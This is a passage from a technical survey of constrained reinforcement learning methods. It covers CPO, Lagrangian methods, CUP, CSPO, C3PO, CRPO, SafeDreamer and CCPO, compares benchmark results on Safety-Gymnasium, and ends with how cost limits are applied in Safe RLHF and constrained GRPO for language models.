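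*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The proof uses occupancy measures, the shares of time that a policy spends on each state and action. Any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the two policies' rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and a known theorem then implies that the gap is zero. The result covers continuous states and actions.

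The earlier choice between two routes illustrates the theorem. The short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, the detour has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the cost limit is 25. This gives D(ν) = max(10 − 50ν, 4) + 25ν. Its minimum, at ν = 0.12, is 7, which equals the best feasible reward.

But at ν = 0.12 both routes are equally good, so the penalty doesn't favor mixing them half and half. The robot always takes the short route, at twice the permitted cost, when ν is slightly below 0.12, and never takes it when ν is slightly above. A program that keeps adjusting ν may therefore switch between costs of 0 and 50, and the cost rate can fail to show this kind of oscillation.

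### What a limited policy class adds

The theorem considers every possible policy, while a network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters matches it closely: at every state, the absolute differences in action probability add up to at most ω. Paternain and colleagues prove that using the network then lowers the minimum of D(ν) by at most

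(B_R + ν′B_C) ω / (1−γ)

where B_R and B_C are the largest reward and cost per step, and ν′ is the ideal multiplier for a limit that is tighter by B_C ω/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.995, ω = 0.01, ν′ = 1 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the loss is at most 4, out of a possible reward of 200. With ω = 0.1 and the same ν′, the loss could reach 40. But the limit in the definition of ν′ would also be tighter by 20, so a limit of 10 would become −10, which no policy can satisfy. ν′ would then be infinite and the bound useless.

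The bound also applies to the minimum of D(ν), which can differ from the reward of a safe policy. If the robot in the route example could not choose at random, its best feasible reward would be 4, but the minimum of D(ν) would still be 7.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks are not flexible enough to satisfy their assumption, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, a Gaussian policy cannot steer left half the time and right the other half without often driving straight ahead.

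Paternain and colleagues also prove that a version of the Lagrangian method converges, but it has to learn a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier ν before each adjustment. Suppose γ = 0.995, costs are at most 1 per step, the limit is 25 and the ideal multiplier is 1. Getting D(ν) to within about 2 units of its minimum, plus any training error, could then take about 7,700 adjustments of ν, each after a complete training run. Practical methods make only one policy update per adjustment. In a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, Paternain and colleagues found that single updates also closed most of the gap, but more slowly. When they forced the policy to treat each large block of the grid as one state, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the policy could not learn the task.

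### Finding a target policy first

As described earlier, FOCOPS (*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*) multiplies the old policy's action probabilities by exp((A − νA_C)/λ), rescales them to sum to one, and trains the network to match the result.

Suppose the robot drives straight through a hazard with probability 1/3 and otherwise steers round it. Driving straight has a cost advantage of +6 and a reward advantage of +2, while steering round has a cost advantage of −3 and a reward advantage of −1. With λ = 10, the target probability of driving straight falls to 0.30 if ν = 0.5 and rises to 0.40 if ν = 0. The safety of the target policy therefore depends on having the right ν.

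CPO's worst-case bound applies to the target policy when λ and ν are both optimal for the current update. Finding them would require a sum or integral over all actions at each state, which is impractical with many controls. FOCOPS keeps λ fixed at a value found by trial and error and adjusts ν by the ordinary Lagrangian rule. The practical algorithm can therefore have the same lag as other Lagrangian methods, as well as error from fitting the network. FOCOPS limits the fitting error by ignoring states where the policy has already changed too much and stopping an update once the average KL divergence exceeds δ.

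CUP reverses the order. It first trains the network to raise reward while discouraging large changes, and then looks for the nearest policy that satisfies

J_C(π) + surrogate change in cost + β√KL ≤ d

CUP uses a multiplier to enforce this condition while training the network with ordinary gradient steps. The term β√KL is a safety margin that grows with the size of the update. The new policy satisfies the constraint if β is large enough to cover the worst possible shift in visited states and CUP solves both steps exactly.

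At β = 0, the condition is the same as CPO's, which the policy on the ledge satisfied while exceeding its limit by almost half. But Yang and colleagues' bound on CUP's violation goes to zero as β does, so it cannot be right for small β.

### Correcting a late multiplier

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) adds an immediate correction to the stored multiplier. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the shortest parameter change that would return a policy to its limit. If the policy is v units over and the cost gradient is b, the length of that change is v/|b|. A steep cost needs a small correction and a flat one needs a large correction. CSPO therefore uses the multiplier

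ν + f v/|b|²

while the policy is over its limit, and plain ν otherwise. The fraction f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the violation the correction aims to remove.

In the experiments, recovery from constraint violations was faster where the cost was flatter. The humanoid took 2.3 rounds of training on average to satisfy the constraints again after violations in the flattest regions, and 6.2 after those in the steepest.

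CSPO's correction to the multiplier depends on the units of the parameters. In the two-parameter example, the policy is 1 unit over its limit and the cost gradient is (0, 10). The stored multiplier is 0.30 and has to exceed 0.40 before cost starts to fall. With f = 0.3, the value used for navigation tasks, the correction adds only 0.003. If the same parameters were measured in units ten times smaller, both gradients would be ten times shorter and the correction would be 0.3, which is enough. CPO avoids this problem because it measures steps by KL divergence, and Belouadah and colleagues suggest a similar measure for future work.

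Another difficulty is that sampling noise makes the estimated cost gradient too long on average, which weakens the correction. The authors also warn that the gradient becomes unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly.

CSPO's correction is zero for every feasible policy, so it does not change which policies are solutions. Belouadah and colleagues prove that if reward and cost are smooth, their method approaches a point where no small change improves the surrogate problem. They also prove that a small enough step reduces the surrogate violation, but only if the violation is large enough. With the two-parameter example's gradients and f = 0.3, their general condition requires a violation of about 167 units.

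### Approaching the limit gradually

C3PO, from *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, discourages the policy from using up its whole margin at once. A *central path* is the series of best policies for a barrier around the unsafe region as the barrier gradually weakens. It leads to the best feasible policy through the inside of the feasible set. C3PO imitates this path by maximising

surrogate reward − κ · max(0, surrogate rise in cost − allowance)

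For a safe policy, the allowance is a fixed share (5% in the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues) of the remaining margin. If the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 15 may raise its cost by 0.5 at the next update and by 0.475 at the one after. If every update used its full allowance, half of the margin would be left after about 14 updates and a tenth after about 45. A policy over its limit has a negative allowance equal to the whole excess, so the penalty pushes its cost all the way back to the limit.

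C3PO is closely related to C-TRPO, but it keeps working when the policy is unsafe and needs no separate recovery step. Milosevic and colleagues prove that with a large enough κ, the penalty gives the same solution as a strict limit on the barrier. The proof treats the action probabilities as the variables, as if the network could represent any policy, and its constraint is on the surrogate cost, not the true cost. They leave stronger guarantees to future work. In the two-parameter example with extra curvature, solving C3PO's update exactly would move the policy from 0.5 under the limit to about 0.5 over it, as with C-TRPO.

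### Alternating between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) needs no multiplier. It estimates the current policy's cost and compares it with the limit plus a small tolerance. If the cost is no higher than that threshold, CRPO takes a step that raises reward and adds the policy to a list. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers cost. The BACKTRACK rule described earlier switches between reward and cost steps in much the same way. CRPO can switch immediately, whereas a Lagrangian method shifts its emphasis only as its multiplier rises or falls.

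At the end of training, CRPO picks one policy at random from the list. Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, this policy's expected reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, and its expected cost exceeds the limit by at most an amount of the same order. Reducing these bounds to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates. They cite an earlier analysis of Lagrangian methods in which the violation shrinks like T^(−1/4), so the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many updates.

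This result covers problems with a finite table of states and actions, where the error also grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For large state spaces, Xu and colleagues analyse a network with two layers and m hidden units. The error in both reward and cost is then of the order of

1/((1−γ)√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5 m^(1/8))

apart from a logarithmic factor. More updates do not reduce the second term, which comes from the limits of the network. Halving it requires 256 times as many hidden units. At γ = 0.995, and with the unstated constants set to 1, reducing it to one unit of cost would take about 10⁴⁶ hidden units. A wider network also needs more updates, because the tolerance in the theorem contains a term proportional to m/√T. The bound shows that the method is sound in the limit but is worth nothing for a network of ordinary size.

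The guarantee also doesn't cover the policies that fail the cost check. With a tolerance of zero, about 44% of policies in the two-parameter example would be over the limit, as with BACKTRACK. CRPO would never pick one of these policies at the end, but the robot would still have to run them to collect batches. The theorem therefore supports safe convergence but doesn't show that exploration is safe.

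### Safety critics that check each action

A safety critic can intervene before a robot acts. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to estimate the probability that an action leads to a catastrophic failure, such as a fall that ends the episode. Their training loss raises the estimates for actions that the current policy is likely to choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so the critic errs toward overestimating the risk of untried actions.

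At each step, the program samples an action from the policy and accepts it only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1−γ)(χ − F), where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the recent failure rate.

This threshold can be extremely strict. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.10 and F = 0.05, it is 0.0005. If one episode in 20 ends in failure, an accurate critic would estimate about 0.05 for a typical action at the start of an episode, so almost no action would pass. The program may often take the least risky of 100 sampled actions instead. LBPO uses the same expression as a limit on cost *advantages*, where it makes more sense because advantages average to zero.

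The policy update has the same form as CPO's but uses the critic's advantages and a stored multiplier. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's probability of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the old policy's failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The last term is CPO's allowed excess. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, Δ would have to be about 28 times ε to cancel that term. Raising every estimate by the same amount would not help, as with CPO's own critic. If the critic underestimates the advantages, Δ is negative and the bound gets looser.

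In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method still reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods.

### A separate multiplier for every state

A policy can meet an average cost limit while being too cautious in safe states and too risky in dangerous ones. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) instead limits the expected future cost from every starting state that has a safe policy. Each state then needs its own multiplier, ν(s), which a network computes from the state. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a library for training simulated self-driving cars, implements this with an output function that keeps every multiplier positive.

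Changing the network's output at one state also changes it at similar states. Suppose ν is 1 near a hazard and 0.8 at a safe spot nearby, and the usual rule would change them to 1.5 and 0.7. If the network has a single parameter w and outputs w and 0.8w, the closest it can get to those values is 1.26 and 1.00. The penalty near the hazard is too low, and the penalty at the safe spot has risen when it should have fallen.

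Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that such errors amplify the oscillations that delayed multiplier updates already cause. The network can also lose the penalty it learned for a hazard once the policy stops going there. To stabilise training, *Feasible Actor-Critic* updates the multipliers less often and leaves them unchanged until the predicted cost is close to the limit.

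Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty on the squared violation, which responds immediately, much like the proportional term in a PID controller. They also calculate a target for each multiplier,

max(0, ν(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) measures how unsafe the policy is from state s and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. The network then learns to match these targets, as it would in ordinary supervised learning. Gradient steps on the network's parameters do not reliably move the multipliers by the intended amounts, while explicit targets at least define what the network should output.

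Under standard assumptions, the multipliers converge, and any policy that training converges to is feasible and optimal. But the network must still be able to represent the targets. In the one-parameter example, 1.26 and 1.00 are already the best possible fit, so training on targets would not remove the error.

### Planning in a learned world model

A program can also predict the consequences of its actions before the robot takes them. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, train a *world model*, a set of networks that predicts future states, rewards and costs from past experience. At every step, the planning version of SafeDreamer does the following:

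1. It samples many short action sequences, some of them from a policy trained for reward, and simulates each one in the world model.
2. It converts the predicted cost of each sequence to the length of a full episode and marks the sequence as safe if the result is below the limit.
3. If enough sequences are safe, it keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
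4. It samples new sequences similar to those it kept, and repeats the process several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the final sequence, and planning starts again.

Suppose a sequence lasts 15 steps, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode. If the model predicts a cost of 1 for a single step inside a hazard, the sequence's cost converts to 1,000/15, or about 67 per episode, so SafeDreamer rejects the sequence if it has enough alternatives. This is stricter than the original limit, which allows 25 such steps in an episode. But if the model predicts a cost of only 0.2 for a step that is certain to be in the hazard, the converted cost is about 13 and the sequence passes.

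Planning also misses dangers beyond the end of the sequence unless a critic estimates them, so Huang and colleagues add a version that subtracts a penalty based on long-term cost, scaled by a PID multiplier. The multiplier depends on the real cost of each episode, so the penalty rises if the world model keeps underestimating costs. A third version runs faster because it trains a policy on 15-step simulations in advance instead of planning at every step.

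Huang and colleagues support SafeDreamer with experiments but give no bound on the true cost. It reached nearly zero cost on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, including tasks where the robot had only camera images. The world model has to be accurate for the sequences the planner selects, which is harder than being accurate on average because a search for high reward and low cost favours sequences whose cost the model underestimates.

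### Guarantees and their assumptions

The table includes CPO for comparison. "ALaM" is the multiplier network of Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Bounded excess over the cost limit | Every update with a solution | Exact averages and an exact solution |
| Lagrangian | Convergence to nearly the best feasible value | After many multiplier updates | Nearly optimal policy for each multiplier, flexible policy class |
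| PID Lagrangian | No bound on cost | – | Well-tuned weights |
| FOCOPS | CPO's bound, for the target policy | Every update from a feasible policy | Optimal λ and ν, no fitting error |
| CUP | Feasible policy | Every update | Both steps exact, β large enough |
| CSPO | Approximate stationary point of the surrogate problem | In the long run | Smooth reward and cost, accurate gradients |
| C3PO | Penalty equivalent to a limit on the barrier | Each idealised update | Large κ, no restriction from the network |
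| CRPO | Small expected violation and loss of reward | Policy drawn at the end | Many updates, extremely wide network |
| Conservative safety critic | Bounded probability of failure | Every update, with high probability | Critic overestimates cost advantages |
| ALaM | Feasible and optimal policy | In the limit | Network can match the target multipliers |
| SafeDreamer | No bound on true cost | – | Accurate world model and critics |

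## How do the methods compare on the same tasks?

Most recent papers that compare CPO with its rivals use the same benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It extends Safety Gym with new robots and tasks, and was released with SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In the navigation tasks, robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes, as in Safety Gym, or drive in circles, which is a new task. In the velocity tasks, robots such as the humanoid earn reward for running and incur cost for moving too fast.

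### Results from one library

The table summarises Ji and colleagues' results on 20 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks. A return of 1 matches that of PPO without a cost limit.

| Method | Navigation tasks within limit | Median return | Velocity tasks within limit | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 0.57 | 6 of 6 | 0.52 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.56 |
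| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.56 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.62 |
| CUP | 11 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.57 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.53 |

The first three methods are *second-order*, meaning they use the matrix H to shape each step, while the others take ordinary gradient steps. On navigation, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian got more than twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian but broke the limit more often. TRPO-Lagrangian has no convex cost constraint, so the higher return probably comes from the trust-region step it shares with CPO. PCPO also uses that step, but its projection seems to lose much of the reward. On the velocity tasks, only PCPO clearly lagged.

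PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on the most tasks, 14, but on seven of them it earned a return below 0.15, so the robot was safe but did little. If we count only tasks with a return of at least 0.15 (an arbitrary cutoff), PPO-Lagrangian and CPO each succeed on seven and TRPO-Lagrangian on eight.

The results also weaken the case that complex robots are CPO's main problem. CPO met the limit on five of the eight navigation tasks with legged robots, including three of four with Doggo, but on only three of the twelve with Point, Car and a racing car. By contrast, it had done worst on Doggo in Safety Gym. But some of the legged tasks were easy to pass. Every method met the limit when the ant pushed a box, and CPO earned no reward when Doggo had to press buttons.

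CPO stayed within the cost limit less reliably when several programs shared control of one body. In seven velocity tasks of this kind, a multi-agent version of CPO exceeded the limit in four and a Lagrangian version in none. One of the four was the humanoid task, where ordinary CPO had almost no cost.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same algorithms from different code libraries. On PointGoal, where the Point robot has to reach goals, CPO's final cost was 1.1 times the limit with SafePO, 2.0 times with OpenAI's original Safety Gym code and 2.1 times with a third library. Across four navigation tasks, CPO's costs were 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.1 to 1.8 times with SafePO. SafePO's version also earned less reward than OpenAI's, most notably when Point pressed buttons (0.12 versus 0.70). OpenAI's implementation may therefore explain part of CPO's poor results in Safety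 Gym, though CPO also exceeded the limit on all four tasks with SafePO.

### CPO, a Lagrangian method and two newer methods

Two later papers directly compare CPO with newer methods. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO, which narrows the trust region near the limit, with nine other methods on eight tasks. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, which strengthens a Lagrangian penalty after a violation, with eleven others on nine tasks. Both groups trained each method five times per task, for 10 million steps each time.

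The table shows five tasks that the papers share. Each cell gives the return, then the final cost, under a cost limit of 25. "M" marks results from Milosevic and colleagues and "B" those from Belouadah and colleagues.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, M | 20.4 / 28.2 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 20.9 / 29.6 | – |
| PointGoal, B | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
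| CarButton, M | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.3 / 39.2 | 1.0 / 36.8 | – |
| CarButton, B | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| Hopper velocity, M | 1,696 / 25.7 | 240 / 38.8 | 1,669 / 20.4 | – |
| Hopper velocity, B | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| Ant velocity, M | 3,107 / 25.1 | 3,211 / 28.9 | 3,099 / 18.8 | – |
| Ant velocity, B | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
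| Humanoid velocity, M | 5,570 / 16.2 | 5,815 / 12.7 | 5,513 / 12.2 | – |
| Humanoid velocity, B | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,497 / 18.0 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on PointGoal in both papers, where the robot has only two controls, but stayed well within it on the humanoid. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern. The type of cost seems to matter more here than the number of joints. In the velocity tasks, cost depends only on the robot's speed, which is probably easier to control than contact with hazards in a changing layout. Cost in the 2017 circle task also depends on a single quantity.

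The second paper also partially replicates the first, since Belouadah and colleagues invented neither CPO nor C-TRPO. In both papers, C-TRPO had a lower final cost than CPO on all three velocity tasks and a higher one on CarButton. On PointGoal, the method with the lower cost differed between the papers. In the second paper, C-TRPO's lower cost on the humanoid came with a return 12% below CPO's.

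CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine of its tasks, and Belouadah and colleagues report that it beat every baseline on navigation. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it earned a reward of 2,008, less than C-TRPO (2,749) and FOCOPS (2,871), which also stayed within the limit.

CPO's scores on PointGoal agree closely across studies, at 28.2, 26.9 and, after conversion, 27.5 from Ji and colleagues. PPO-Lagrangian's scores vary much more. Its final cost on CarButton was 39 in one paper, 26 in another and 12 in the third, and its return on PointGoal was more than twice as high in the second paper as in the first. One reason may be that Milosevic and colleagues measured the last policy, whereas Belouadah and colleagues used the last 100 rounds of training. Another may be the multiplier's settings, since Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian is very sensitive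 to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. One paper's "Lagrangian baseline" can therefore be much stronger than another's.

### How the measure changes the ranking

Final cost says little about safe exploration, because it ignores all the earlier policies. Milosevic and colleagues therefore also measured *cost regret*, the amount by which each policy exceeded the limit, added up over training. Policies below the limit count as zero, so they cannot offset the violations of others. These are their results for PointGoal, including P3O, which subtracts a fixed multiple of any excess cost from the reward:

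| Method | Return | Final cost | Total excess during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 22.4 | 45.2 | 11,716 |
| C-TRPO | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |
| CPO | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 |
| PCPO | 18.8 | 28.9 | 2,674 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 | 28.4 | 4,095 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 | 22.5 | 5,136 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.1 | 21.8 | 2,234 |
| P3O | 5.7 | 17.1 | 1,215 |

PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit and CPO did not, but PPO-Lagrangian's total excess was twice CPO's. With batches of 20,000 steps, 10 million steps would produce 500 policies, and the average excess per policy would be about 10 for PPO-Lagrangian and 5 for CPO.

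CPO had a smaller total excess than both PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks. The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian is more informative because both methods use a trust region. TRPO-Lagrangian's total was typically about twice CPO's. CPO had a smaller total than the PID version on five tasks and a larger one on three.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Safety Gym, where the Lagrangian methods had much lower cost rates than CPO over the whole of training. Periods below the limit can offset periods above it in a cost rate, but not in cost regret. Ji and colleagues saw such oscillation in PPO-Lagrangian, which spent more of training than CPO did both far above and far below the limit. Regret is the better measure for a robot that learns on the factory floor, and by that measure the 2017 claim about CPO looks stronger than it did after Safety Gym.

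C-TRPO's improvement over CPO also varies by task. C-TRPO reduced total excess from CPO's 1,324 to 244 on the ant, from 1,142 to 105 on HalfCheetah and from 3,568 to 1,056 on the hopper. These differences are larger than the reported uncertainty. On three of the four navigation tasks, however, the two methods' totals were within 4% of each other. The narrower trust region seems to help most when a robot starts safe and gradually speeds up towards its limit.

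A third measure, the share of unsafe policies, can reverse the ranking again because it ignores how large each violation is. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each method produces 100 policies. One method alternates between costs of 24 and 26, so 50 of its policies are unsafe, with a total excess of 50. The other has 90 policies at 19 and ten at 75, so only ten are unsafe, but their total excess is 500.

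Belouadah and colleagues counted unsafe policies, meaning those over the cost limit, after the first 30% of training, which leaves about 350 policies per run. On PointGoal, CSPO had 66 unsafe policies and PPO-Lagrangian had 112. On the ant, both had about 122, but CSPO took an average of 5 rounds of training to return to safety, while PPO-Lagrangian took 14. When Point had to press buttons, CSPO had 104 unsafe policies and PPO-Lagrangian had 83. Across the nine tasks, about 4% to 35% of CSPO's policies were over the limit, even though its average cost late in training was always under it. When the average is 24 and the limit is 25, for example, even small fluctuations can put a policy over the limit.

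### Counting safe episodes

*SteinGate* measures the share of episodes that stay within a cost limit of 25 during the last fifth of training. In these experiments, SteinGate's test decides when CPO's own update should switch to reducing cost. The paper also tests EVO, which fits a statistical model to the highest costs. The results are averages over six training runs, and the returns count only episodes within the limit.

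| Task | Share within limit: CPO | EVO | SteinGate | Return: CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26% | 99% | 99% | 19.2 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| CarGoal | 26% | 100% | 100% | 22.9 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| PointCircle | 78% | 99% | 99% | 47.2 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| CarCircle | 58% | 100% | 100% | 18.2 | 15.6 | 16.8 |

On the circle tasks, SteinGate achieved nearly perfect safety with a small loss of reward. On the goal tasks, it lost about half of the return. Both methods use the same update, so the switching test and the stricter target it enforces probably account for most of the difference. But these results don't show whether a simpler change would work as well, such as running ordinary CPO with a limit of 10 instead of 25.

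CPO's 26% is surprisingly low for individual episodes. If a few very costly episodes dominate the average, as Tetteh and Fleming found, most episodes should be within the limit even when the average is slightly above it. The count may use costs already averaged over several episodes. These averages would cluster around 27, and most would fall just above the limit of 25. The percentages would then measure how often CPO's average was over the limit, and would be of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters.

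### A method that aims for no violations at all

Cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO) drops the cost budget altogether. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, argue that expected cost doesn't tell a robot whether it is heading for trouble, especially once violations are rare. They train a critic to estimate a risk score between 0 and 1 for each state:

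F(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ wₜ uₜ ]

Here uₜ measures how unsafe the state at step t is, from 0 for a safe state towards 1 for a severe violation. The weight wₜ starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 − uₜ after each step, so violations count less after a serious one. If u could only be 0 or 1, F would be the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, F would be 0.82 for a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps and 0.13 for one that is certain to happen in 200. For a deterministic robot and policy, F is zero when the robot will never violate a constraint.

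Each CCPO update combines a direction that raises reward with one that lowers risk. If they conflict, CCPO removes from each the part that opposes the other, scales the results to equal length, and adds them. In the two-parameter example, with cost standing in for risk, the reward direction is (3, 4) and the risk-reducing direction is (0, −10). After the removal they become (3, 0) and (4.8, −3.6), and the combined direction is proportional to (3, −1). A step of length 0.141 in that direction raises reward by 0.22 and lowers cost by 0.45. CPO, starting at the cost limit, would gain 0.42 in reward and leave cost unchanged.

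Hao and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a small enough fixed step, every such update improves both reward and risk, and the policy gets close to the minimum risk within a bounded number of updates. With the extra curvature of 100 from the earlier example, the step would have to be shorter than about 0.063 to lower cost, which is less than half the radius of CPO's trust region.

In a simulated emergency-braking problem, CCPO stayed safe from every starting state that Hao and colleagues tested, and on average it came within 1.05% of the best possible performance. The constrained baselines were either further from the optimum or unsafe from some states. CCPO also had low violation rates on four nonlinear control tasks. These results don't show where CCPO belongs in the ranking above, because it solves a different problem. A policy that spends 20 steps in hazards would be feasible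 under a budget of 25 but would count as a failure under CCPO.

### How much weight the comparisons can bear

Every comparison except the library study comes from a team proposing a new method, and such teams usually know how to tune their own method better than the others. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's recovery parameter to 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for velocity tasks, but kept each baseline's settings the same for all tasks. They also tested a version of CSPO that adjusts the parameter automatically. It was similarly safe and did not consistently earn more reward, so tuning probably explains only part of CSPO's success.

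An apparent mismatch of units in OmniSafe's CPO code may have weakened CPO in some comparisons. Belouadah and colleagues ran their baselines with OmniSafe, and the SteinGate experiments took most of theirs from it. If nothing else in the library corrects the mismatch, methods in several papers have beaten a weakened CPO, and the CPO scores in those papers agree closely partly because they share the same mistake. Someone could test this by correcting the units and rerunning a single task.

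Five runs per task are also too few to detect small differences between methods. On PointGoal, Milosevic and colleagues report a final cost of 29.6 for C-TRPO, with an interval from about 26 to 45, which contains most of CPO's interval from 25 to 32. Like Belouadah and colleagues, they report the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This makes averages more stable, but it can make a method look safe even when one run in five far exceeds the cost limit. For example, if five runs end with costs of 22, 23, 24, 25 and 200, the middle three average 24, which is within the limit, while the ordinary mean is 59.

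The C-TRPO, CSPO and SteinGate papers tested legged robots only in velocity tasks. Their navigation tasks all used Point, Car or the racing car, so none of the papers tested a complex robot among hazards, the combination on which CPO failed most clearly in Safety Gym.

All of these benchmark results also come from simulation. Ji and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and list tests on physical robots as future work. Because a simulator can restart after every collision, a method can score well even after producing a hundred unsafe policies, any one of which could end an experiment on a real robot.

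## Do these guarantees carry over to language models?

A language model also follows a policy when it writes a response. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of many thousands. The episode ends when the response is complete. The policy has billions of parameters instead of thousands. Rewards and costs usually arrive only at the end, when a scoring model evaluates the whole response.

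Safe convergence is usually enough for language models, because users don't see what a model writes during training. Milosevic and colleagues put fine-tuning for harmlessness in this category. A per-update guarantee would matter more for a model that can act on real systems while it trains.

### Harmlessness as a cost limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added cost limits to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model to people's choices between responses. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model was trained to score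 unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

The original constraint required a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Harmless responses have negative costs, so four at −2 can offset one harmful response at 8.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B with PPO and a Lagrangian penalty. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. The adjustable penalty gave better results than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. But the penalty doesn't explain the whole improvement, because each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

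### Newer ways to enforce the limit

Many later methods keep the Lagrangian multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a multiplier with PPO and uses the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic because it compares several responses to the same prompt.

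GRPO normally divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that this division can cancel the effect of the multiplier. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm scores of 0.1 and 0.5, and the reward is 1 minus the score. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. With a multiplier of 4, subtracting four times the harm score from each reward gives 0.5 and −1.5, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. In Han's experiments, the multiplier rose above 3 and the model became no safer. Constrained GRPO avoids this by standardising reward and cost separately before it applies the multiplier, which makes the advantages in the example +5 and −5.

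*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The paper proves that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most R/w, where R is the largest reward and w is the penalty's weight. With rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 caps the excess at 0.1. If rewards can be as low as −R, the same cap requires twice the weight. The proof covers the best policy, which training may not find. The experiments also used a moderate weight chosen without reference to R.

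Other methods enforce safety at different points:

- **After training.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test on held-out data and returns only models that pass it, so that a returned model meets the limit with high probability.
- **While the model writes.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it chooses tokens.
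- **In the objective.** Agnihotri maximises one goal while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, with a formula for each update.
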